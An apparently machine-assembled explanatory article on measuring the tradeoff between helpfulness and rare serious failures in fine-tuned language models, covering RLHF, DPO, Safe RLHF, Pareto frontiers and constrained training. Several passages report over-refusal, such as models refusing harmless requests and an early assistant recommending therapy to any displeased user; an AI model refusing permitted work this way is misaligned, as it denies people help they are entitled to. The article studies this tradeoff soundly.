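# Estimating and reporting the tradeoff between helpfulness and rare failures in fine-tuned models

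## Helpfulness, rare failures and the curve between them

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. The model can be described as a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible response $y$ to a request $x$. Because a policy is probabilistic, a model that responds well nearly every time can still produce something seriously harmful once in many thousands of requests, such as dangerous medical advice or working instructions for a weapon. Those responses lie in the tail of the distribution, its rare and worst part.

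Fine-tuning changes both a model's average response and its rare failures, and a setting that improves one often makes the other worse. A developer can therefore choose among many possible models, some more helpful and some less prone to serious failure. The public usually sees only one pair of numbers, for the model the developer released.

### Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample requests, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each word or word fragment in those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this first step in training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the overall effect of fine-tuning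 with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model without fine-tuning names George W. Bush, then rambles about governors, executive orders and calendar facts. A fine-tuned model gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons, which people often find easier to supply than expert demonstrations. Labelers see several responses to the same request and rank them. Developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ for how much people would like it. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

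$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point gap in reward score means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a two-point gap means an 88% chance. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The trouble is that the reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

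$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own responses, which is zero when the two models are identical. A large $\beta$ holds the model near its starting point and a small one gives training more freedom. The problem has an exact solution, in which the odds between any two responses are

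$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward model scores a harmful response one point below a harmless one. Training then makes the harmful response about 7 times rarer relative to the harmless one with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 150 times rarer with $\beta = 0.2$. Its probability does not reach zero in either case. If the reward model instead scores the harmful response higher, training makes it more common.

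Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that solution backwards. If the best policy is a known function of the reward, then the reward gap between two responses is also a known function of the policy, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model. Their method, DPO for short, takes pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ and minimizes

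$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most force on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

A single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which need to be measured separately to estimate the tradeoff between them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank responses once for each. For the request "How to become a serial killer", a complete answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness, so a labeler who can give only one ranking has to decide privately how much each counts. Dai and colleagues used the two sets of rankings to fit a reward model for helpfulness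 and a *cost model* for harm. Annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and the researchers used these labels to set the cost model's boundary at zero, so that a positive cost means a harmful response. Training can then combine the two scores in a weighted sum, or maximize reward under a limit on cost.

### The "alignment tax"

Researchers first framed the tradeoff as a loss of ability. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set out the aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and tested whether pursuing it would "tax" a model's abilities. They put 14 sample conversations before each request. On programming tests, this prompt made the smaller models do worse but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), do better. In March 2022 Ouyang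 and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for InstructGPT's losses on several public tests of reading and translation. They greatly reduced those losses by mixing in more training on the kind of text the model first learned from. A month later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported severe taxes for small models and "bonuses" for large ones. They also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models fitted only to helpfulness comparisons or only to harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance on the other kind. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which the team attributed to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

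Papers still use the word "tax", usually for a single difference. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. The definition is sound, but it covers only one of the many models that safety training could have produced. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares fine-tuning recipes in Hausa. One supervised recipe led the model to refuse harmless requests, while the DPO variants refused more accurately but wrote poor Hausa. No recipe was safe, helpful and fluent at once, and the paper describes the tax as a trade-off surface instead of a single cost. A broader survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence favors measuring safety and usefulness together over assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

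### Operating points, domination and the frontier

Measuring helpfulness and rare failures together takes two numbers per model. Helpfulness can be measured as the share of responses that raters prefer to a fixed baseline's. The *failure probability* is the chance that a human or automated judge finds the model's response seriously harmful when the request comes from a stated population. The definition includes both the population and the judge because changing either can change the result. For example, a model will fail far more often on requests that attackers wrote than on ordinary ones. The failure probability does not reflect how bad each failure is, but other measures of the tail do. A model or setting's *operating point* is the pair of values it achieves.

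Suppose a developer has saved five checkpoints, versions of a model from different stages or settings of training. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness (% preferred to baseline) | Serious failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 5 |
| B | 64 | 20 |
| C | 62 | 35 |
| D | 70 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 90 |

Which of these could the developer throw away without regret?

One operating point *dominates* another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is more helpful and fails less often, and D dominates E because it is equally helpful and fails less than half as often, so C and E can be dropped. Nothing in the table dominates A, B or D, and these three form the *frontier*, or Pareto frontier, of the set. Choosing among them means accepting more failures in exchange for more helpfulness. Going from A to B gains 9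 points of helpfulness for 15 more failures per 100,000 requests, and going from B to D gains 6 points for 20 more. Each point gained therefore brings more extra failures in the second step than in the first. Whether the gain is still worthwhile depends on how badly a failure harms the people it affects, which the table does not show.

Suppose this developer releases D and reports 70% and 40, and a competitor reports the same two numbers for a different model. The first developer can halve its failures only by falling back to B, which would lower helpfulness by 6 points. The competitor has an unreleased checkpoint at 69.5% and 20 failures. At ten million requests a day, that checkpoint would prevent 2,000 serious failures daily and lower helpfulness by only half a point, but nobody outside the company could tell this from the published pair. The problem would be worse if a developer released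 E, because its single published pair would not show that D existed.

Published research already contains curves of this kind, though often with other quantities on the axes. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) follows two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, through six checkpoints per training run. It plots the gain on one target value against the adverse effect across the model's values as a whole, and joins the undominated checkpoints into a frontier for each method. Rafailov and colleagues compared training algorithms by plotting reward against KL divergence from the starting model, over 22 runs with different settings. They reasoned that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily an improvement if the model had to move much further to get it, which applies here too. In their test, generating film reviews with positive sentiment, DPO's curve dominated that of PPO, the reinforcement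 learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

A curve through trained models gives only a lower bound on what is achievable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates the true limit for reward against KL divergence, in summarization and in safety, and compares it with what real algorithms reach. PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, both fall short of the limit, while the much simpler method of drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest score comes close to it. So even a checkpoint that no other checkpoint dominates may leave room for improvement.

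### Moving along the frontier and pushing it outward

Several settings move a model from one operating point to another: the share of safety examples in the training data, the weights on the two objectives, the length of training, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and the threshold at which a filter blocks a response. With a given method, changing one of these usually reduces both failures and helpfulness, or increases both. If the model was already on the frontier, the change moves it *along* the frontier.

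Pushing the frontier *outward* means reaching a point that the old method could not. Say the developer in the example replaces D with a new model at 64% helpfulness. If the new model fails 20 times per 100,000 requests, the developer has only moved along the old curve to B. If it fails 12 times, the frontier has shifted outward, because the old method produced 20 failures at that level of helpfulness. Customers see a safer and less helpful model in both cases, so the developer needs the old curve to know whether the frontier has shifted.

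In *Constitutional AI*, an early example of moving the curve outward, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels for harm with an AI model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles. They plotted harmlessness against helpfulness over the course of training. Their older models, trained on human feedback, showed a tradeoff between the two, while the new ones were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The plot contains no failure rates, because its axes show relative scores from crowdworkers' comparisons. The scores also depended on the crowdworkers' instructions, which were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. This narrowed the gap in harmlessness between the older models.

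A more recent example is the training method in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits and penalizes unsafe responses in proportion to their severity. Older training taught models either to comply or to refuse. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the earlier o3, and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the training method caused the improvement. The paper's controlled experiments are better evidence, and their results also favor the new method.

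Training for both safety and helpfulness does not guarantee a better tradeoff between them. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to fine-tune four open models to carry out tasks with simulated tools. The models were trained for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other in both orders, and for both at once. The results fell roughly along one line, with helpfulness decreasing as safety increased. Training for both at once only produced another point on that line, even though the training data included behavior that scored well on both. This was visible because the experiment covered many configurations; the combined version alone would have given a respectable pair of scores but no line to compare them with.

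The distinction also affects what people who want safer models should ask for. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* separates better safety techniques, which push the frontier outward, from a larger "safety budget", which means that the developer gives up more usefulness for safety. Both help if the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up. Redwood Research doubts that developers always do this, because a company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may adopt measures that satisfy those groups even if others would prevent more harm. Such a company could give up a good deal of helpfulness and still release a dominated model.

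## Whether safety and helpfulness conflict at all

Estimating the tradeoff between helpfulness and serious failures is useful only if no single achievable model is best on both, since developers would otherwise simply choose that model. Control engineering gives some reason to expect a tradeoff. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even a simple controller for an industrial plant performs worse on average once its designers protect it against worst-case disturbances, though the paper calls such tradeoffs poorly understood in language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes much further, stating in its definition of the "safety tax" that fine-tuning for safety "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

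That stronger claim has three premises:

1. Helpfulness and safety are separate quantities, and the tests in use can tell them apart.
2. With a given model and training method, changes that improve one make the other worse.
3. No other method would avoid the loss.

A developer can have a curve worth drawing even if a better method exists somewhere. The word "inevitably" requires that none does.

Safety and helpfulness are hard to measure separately. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material, including school science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then gave one-letter answers to dangerous requests too, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, classified many of those letters as unsafe. On a plot, these incoherent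 models would appear to have become dangerous.

The same experiments also cast doubt on the idea that safety and helpfulness conflict steadily during training. Accuracy on the new task rose in nearly every run, while harmful responses generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then rarer again. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as at the start and somewhat better at their tasks. A developer who stopped after the first pass would often have kept a model that was both less safe and less accurate than a later one. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, however, ended up more harmful than it was at the start.

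### One training method, many configurations

Plaut's tool-use experiment is a more direct test because it trained the same models toward different goals. Its benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks, most of them legitimate but risky requests. A second model simulates the tools' outputs, and a third gives the finished transcript separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. In one task, the user asks to increase a named patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but does not say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

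Under ToolEmu's original instructions, the helpfulness score in effect measured whether the model had completed the task *safely*. Plaut removed every reference to safety from those instructions. Across his training data, the new helpfulness score had almost no relation to the safety score, with a straight-line fit accounting for about 1% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.01$). So if training moves the two scores in opposite directions, the scoring alone does not explain it.

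For training data, Plaut ran 27 models and variants on every task, producing 3,888 transcripts, and paired transcripts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 for one goal, both at once, or one after the other. He also varied DPO's penalty $\beta$, the size of the updates, the judge, and the random split of the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing, for 480 combinations in all. He always tested a model with a different judge from the one used in training, so the model could not do well just by learning the training judge's quirks.

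Plaut had expected helpfulness training to wear away the safety that the original developers had built in. There turned out to be little to wear away, because all four models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking what the user needed. He therefore trained them for safety first and helpfulness second, and calculated how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

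Here $S$ and $H$ stand for safety and helpfulness training. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training removed all of the earlier safety gain, and 1 means that it removed none. The average was 0.84 at both settings of $\beta$, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. When safety training came second, it left only 11% of the helpfulness gain at one setting and 4% at the other.

The second round of training reduced safety only slightly, but it also added little helpfulness, and Plaut could not rule out that his helpfulness training was simply weak. The 84% therefore does not show that the models escaped the tradeoff. The evidence for a tradeoff comes from the full set of configurations, including joint training. When Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, the fitted line sloped downward, with $R^2 = 0.77$.

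The tasks allow a model to be both safe and helpful, so the tradeoff line may reflect this way of training rather than an inherent conflict between the two. A model that looks up the missing information and then acts, as in some of the training data, typically scores 3 on both. With Qwen 3 32B as the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.39 and 2.25 before Plaut's training.

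Plaut suggests that joint training may have had too little data: 2,093 pairs from one judge and 3,580 from the other, while every single-goal dataset had more than 10,000. The rule for choosing pairs may also have mattered. In the joint data, the better transcript had to lead by at least 2 points on the *average* of the two scores. A transcript that scores 3 on both leads a flat refusal (3 for safety, 0 for helpfulness) by only 1.5, and it leads a reckless success (0 and 3) by the same amount. The joint data therefore never paired the ideal behavior with either extreme, only with transcripts that were worse on both scores. The missing comparisons would be the most useful ones for moving a model off the tradeoff line.

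The experiment also covers only one benchmark, four fairly small models and plain DPO with low-rank updates, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. It measures only averages, and average safety can improve while the worst failures stay just as common. The 72 test tasks are too few to reveal this. A model with a 4% rate of serious failure has about a 5% chance of completing all 72 without one.

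### Why models from different developers do not form a frontier

Three studies from 2026 looked for the tradeoff by testing released models, which is much cheaper than training new ones. All three used over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as the measure of lost helpfulness, but each reached a different answer.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation ($-0.032$) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The correlation would be clearly negative if safer models refused more harmless requests. However, the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the dangerous ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published figures is about $-0.40$, although with only 20 models left, that could be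 chance. The study's two judges also disagreed about harm. The over-refusal rates they assigned to the models correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Such noise tends to pull any correlation toward zero.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts and found a strong tradeoff. Safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, were safe on 98–99% of dangerous prompts but helped with only 78–84% of harmless ones. The benchmark favors prompts on which models disagree, and its harmless prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so I expect a weaker correlation on ordinary requests.

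*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness within two model families, but almost none across all the models tested. The study put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, along with a harmless rewrite of each one. Across all 72 models, the rank correlation between violations and over-refusal was $-0.099$. It was $-0.893$ among the seven Claude models and $-0.821$ among the seven Gemini models, so within each family, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

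An invented example shows how a tradeoff can vanish when families are pooled. Two developers each release three models:

| Developer | Model | Harmful instructions followed (%) | Harmless instructions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 9 | 26 |
| First | B | 15 | 16 |
| First | C | 21 | 6 |
| Second | D | 49 | 30 |
| Second | E | 55 | 20 |
| Second | F | 61 | 10 |

Within each family, every 6-point drop in violations comes with a 10-point rise in over-refusal, a correlation of $-1$. Across all six models, the correlation is exactly zero. The second developer's models are worse on both measures on average, and this difference between families offsets the within-family tradeoff in the pooled correlation. Something similar probably happened in the hospital study, where the average violation rate ranged from 13.5% for Claude to 80.7% for Llama, a far wider gap than within either the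 Claude or the Gemini family. Pooling can also produce an apparent tradeoff that no single developer faces.

The within-family results are closer to what a developer needs, but each is based on seven models. Nakao and Takemoto looked at these two families after noticing a pattern in them, and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The models within a family also differ in size and generation, so even they are not different settings of one system.

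A frontier describes the options open to one developer with a given set of methods and resources. A scatter plot of released models reflects both how good each developer's options were and which one each developer picked. Anthropic, for example, could not have released OpenAI's model instead of its own. A correlation also describes all the models in the plot, including dominated ones, while the frontier consists only of the models that are not dominated.

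A single correlation of 0.836 does not show how much the models differ. Of the 14 models for which Deniz and colleagues give both scores in their main results, 8 are dominated, meaning another model does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Claude 3.5, for example, was safe on 99.3% of dangerous prompts and helped with 67.8% of harmless ones, while OpenAI's GPT-120B scored 99.4% and 87.3%. Among the undominated models, the amount of helpfulness given up for added safety varies widely. Gemma-3-27B was 30 percentage points safer than Gemini 3 and helped with only 0.3 points fewer harmless requests.

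On OR-Bench, the test behind Al Hasan and Biswas's near-zero correlation, only two models are undominated. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of harmless requests and had no recorded harmful responses. Mistral-7B refused slightly fewer harmless requests, 0.04%, but gave harmful responses to 13.8% of dangerous ones. Qwen is better for most purposes, so these results show little tradeoff. The conflict may be small, or the test may just be too easy to separate the best models.

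### When a conflict is unavoidable

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approached the question mathematically. In their main setup, a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of some task and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for predicting a set of safety examples badly. The capability gap $G_f$ is how much worse the resulting model predicts the task responses than an ideal model would. They prove that

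$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only requests $x$ that occur in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is the request's share of the safety data, and $\hat{\mu}(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the responses to it in the safety data and the task data, respectively. If the datasets share no requests, or have identical responses to every request they share, the sum is zero and safety does not reduce capability.

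Despite the paper's title, this result is an upper bound on the loss, so it identifies cases without a conflict but does not prove that one exists elsewhere. The same setup also shows where a conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a request is equally common in both datasets, but the task data always pair it with an answer and the safety data always pair it with a refusal. No policy can match both. The best compromise answers with probability $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is half the time when $\lambda = 1$ and a tenth of the time when $\lambda = 9$. For a model flexible enough to learn any response to any request, such contradictions between the datasets are the only source of unavoidable loss.

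Real models use the same parameters for many kinds of request, so training on one kind can change behavior on another even when the examples never contradict each other. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to avoid this.

Chen and colleagues found limited support for the role of overlap. They first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions, and then fine-tuned it on other data while trying to preserve what it had learned. The capability gap was smallest with code-editing examples, which look least like Orca, and larger with Alpaca, another set of general instructions. Orca was a stand-in for safety data, so the experiment tests whether similar datasets interfere with each other but does not measure dangerous responses.

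### Reducing the conflict

If some of the loss comes from shared parameters, changing which parameters get updated should reduce it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) tests this on attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text. A Mistral model scored 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after updates to the heads most sensitive for general ability. Removing the part of each update that worked against the other objective raised the score to 51%, and combining that correction with a better choice of heads raised it to 53%. Across the models tested, the combined method dominated ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, so at least some of the loss came from the fine-tuning method.

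OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the training target instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem using two requests for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, the older o3 model gave a full answer, which was dangerous. When the wording was more suspicious, it refused outright, which was useless to a legitimate user.

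The new method gives each response a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and rewards their product, $r = h \cdot s$. In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer earns $1 \times 0 = 0$, a flat refusal earns $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a general explanation that leaves out the operational details and points to professional standards earns $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. According to Chen and colleagues, the two objectives no longer require contradictory responses to the same request.

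For the controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer when a request could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and about equally safe otherwise. It was also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests and by a small margin for the rest. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version more helpful in 30%.

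This is good evidence that safety and helpfulness don't inevitably conflict, although the size of the gain is less certain. The automated helpfulness scale gives credit for safety information and harmless alternatives, so much of the improvement on malicious requests is not help with what the user wanted. The scale also covers only responses judged safe, which are a different set for each version. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior to allow general information it had previously refused, which may explain some of the gain. The human reviewers never saw that policy, which makes their agreement more convincing. The new version was slightly less safe in one area, malicious requests about illicit behavior, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably mild.

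The comparison also includes only one operating point per method. A refusal-trained model with other settings might have been safer than either version, though less helpful, so the experiment cannot show that the whole curve moved outward. The new reward still requires choosing a point on the curve, because multiplying helpfulness by safety sets a rate at which extra helpfulness can make up for some harm. For example, a response with $h = 1$ and a mild violation, $s = 0.7$, gets a reward of 0.7, which is more than the fully safe explanation's 0.6.

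## Weighted sums and safety limits in training

A developer can also set the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety directly, by choosing a weight for harm and accepting whatever amount of harm results. Alternatively, the developer can choose an acceptable amount of harm and let the training process determine the weight. In both cases, the usual measure of harm is average cost, the mean score that a learned cost model gives to the policy's responses.

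### A weight or a limit

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy's responses and $J_C(\pi)$ their average cost. *Scalarization* combines several objectives into one number, most often a weighted sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi)$$

The developer picks the weight $w$ before training and learns the resulting cost afterwards. *Constrained training* reverses this, because the developer picks a limit $d$:

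$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Both versions normally keep the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can count as part of $J_R$.

The standard way to solve the second problem is to fold the limit into the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training chooses the policy to maximize $L$ and the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative and $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy that maximizes $L$ also maximizes the weighted sum with $w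 = \lambda$. Constrained training therefore maximizes a weighted sum whose weight adjusts until the policy meets the limit. This equivalence can fail if the frontier has a dent.

### The multiplier as a price of harm

Let $V(d)$ be the highest average reward possible under the limit $d$. As $d$ changes, $V(d)$ traces the frontier. Suppose the best policy at $d$ uses up the whole limit and has multiplier $\lambda$. That policy also maximizes the weighted sum with weight $\lambda$, so for any other policy $\pi'$:

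$$J_R(\pi') - \lambda J_C(\pi') \le V(d) - \lambda d$$

Now let $\pi'$ be the best policy under some other limit $d'$. Its cost is at most $d'$, which gives:

$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda\,(d' - d)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda$. It touches the frontier at $d$, and the frontier never rises above it, so if the frontier is smooth at $d$, its slope there is $\lambda$. A multiplier of 5 means that loosening the limit slightly would raise helpfulness by about 5 points per unit of additional harm allowed. A developer who keeps the limit where it is has implicitly decided that avoiding a unit of harm is worth about 5 points of helpfulness.

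An invented example shows the whole calculation. A developer's model receives three kinds of borderline request and can answer each one in full or cautiously. For each kind, the table gives the effect of answering every such request in full, per 1,000 requests overall.

| Kind of request | Helpfulness gained | Harm added | Helpfulness per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry homework | 30 | 2 | 15 |
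| Medicine doses | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Picking locks | 12 | 6 | 2 |

The developer sets a limit of 4 units of harm. The best policy uses them where each unit adds the most helpfulness. It answers all the chemistry questions in full (2 units) and half the dose questions in full (2 units), and it treats every lock question cautiously. That gains $30 + 10 = 40$ points. With a limit of 5, the model could answer another quarter of the dose questions in full and gain 5 more points, so the slope of the frontier and the multiplier are both 5. With that multiplier, the net value of full answers is $30 - 5 \times 2 = 20$ for chemistry, $20 - 5 \times 4 = 0$ for doses and $12 - 5 \times 6 = -18$ for locks.

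A developer using a weighted sum would struggle to reach the same policy. With any weight between 2 and 5, the model learns to answer every dose question, causing 6 units of harm, and with any weight between 5 and 15, it learns to answer none, causing 2 units. Even at exactly 5, the weighted sum is the same whatever share of dose questions the model answers. In real training, the KL penalty makes the jumps between policies less abrupt.

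An adaptive multiplier searches for the price with a simple rule:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

With a step size of $\eta = 0.3$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ starting at 0, the model first answers everything, causing 12 units of harm. The multiplier rises to 2.4 and the model stops answering lock questions. Harm is now 6, still over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.6 a step until it reaches 5.4. The model then stops answering dose questions too, harm falls to 2, and the multiplier drops back to 4.8. Harm then alternates between 6 and 2, so it averages 4, which is the limit, although no model in the sequence has a harm of 4.

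### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2023. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that already followed instructions, and put it through three rounds of the same procedure:

1. The current model writes three to six responses to each prompt, and the annotators' two rankings and safety labels train the reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attack the model and add the prompts that succeed.
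2. The language model generates new responses, both models score them, and PPO updates the policy to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. The multiplier rises if average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. Steps 2 and 3 then alternate until the round ends.

Separate rankings made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

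Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. No training run can check every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead and added a margin to make harmful responses rarer. For Beaver-v3, the third-round model, they required an average cost of −3 or less, well on the safe side of the cost model's boundary.

On the team's evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. Human raters also found Beaver-v3 much more helpful. The evaluation prompts include many successful attacks, so 2.45% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The improvement reflects three rounds of new data as well as the adaptive multiplier.

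To test the multiplier, the team trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the low and high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. This is surprising in theory, because on a frontier without dents some fixed weight should do as well as any limit. That weight may lie between the ones they tried, such as between 2 and 5, or changing the weight during training may itself help. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

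### Two models instead of three

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce this to two by applying the idea behind DPO twice. They first use DPO on the helpfulness rankings to train a model $\pi_r$, whose probabilities stand in for the reward. The best policy for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost then differs from $\pi_r$ only because of the cost, and the cost gap between two responses is

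$$c(y_1) - c(y_2) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]$$

The more harmful a response is, the rarer it should be in the final model compared with the model trained only for helpfulness. Training fits $\pi$ to the harmlessness rankings through this formula, so it needs no separate cost model. People then judge whether samples from the new model are safe, the multiplier is adjusted up or down accordingly, and training repeats.

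Du and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds of this, both the loss of reward and any excess over the limit shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from errors caused by limited data. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly below the limit, which is reasonable because a model can always refuse. Its other conditions are unrealistic. It treats the probability of each response as separately adjustable, which a neural network does not allow, and its error terms grow with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses. The guarantee is also only for a model drawn at random from all $K$ rounds. In the example above, that model would answer either all the dose questions or none, so the limit would hold only on average over the draw.

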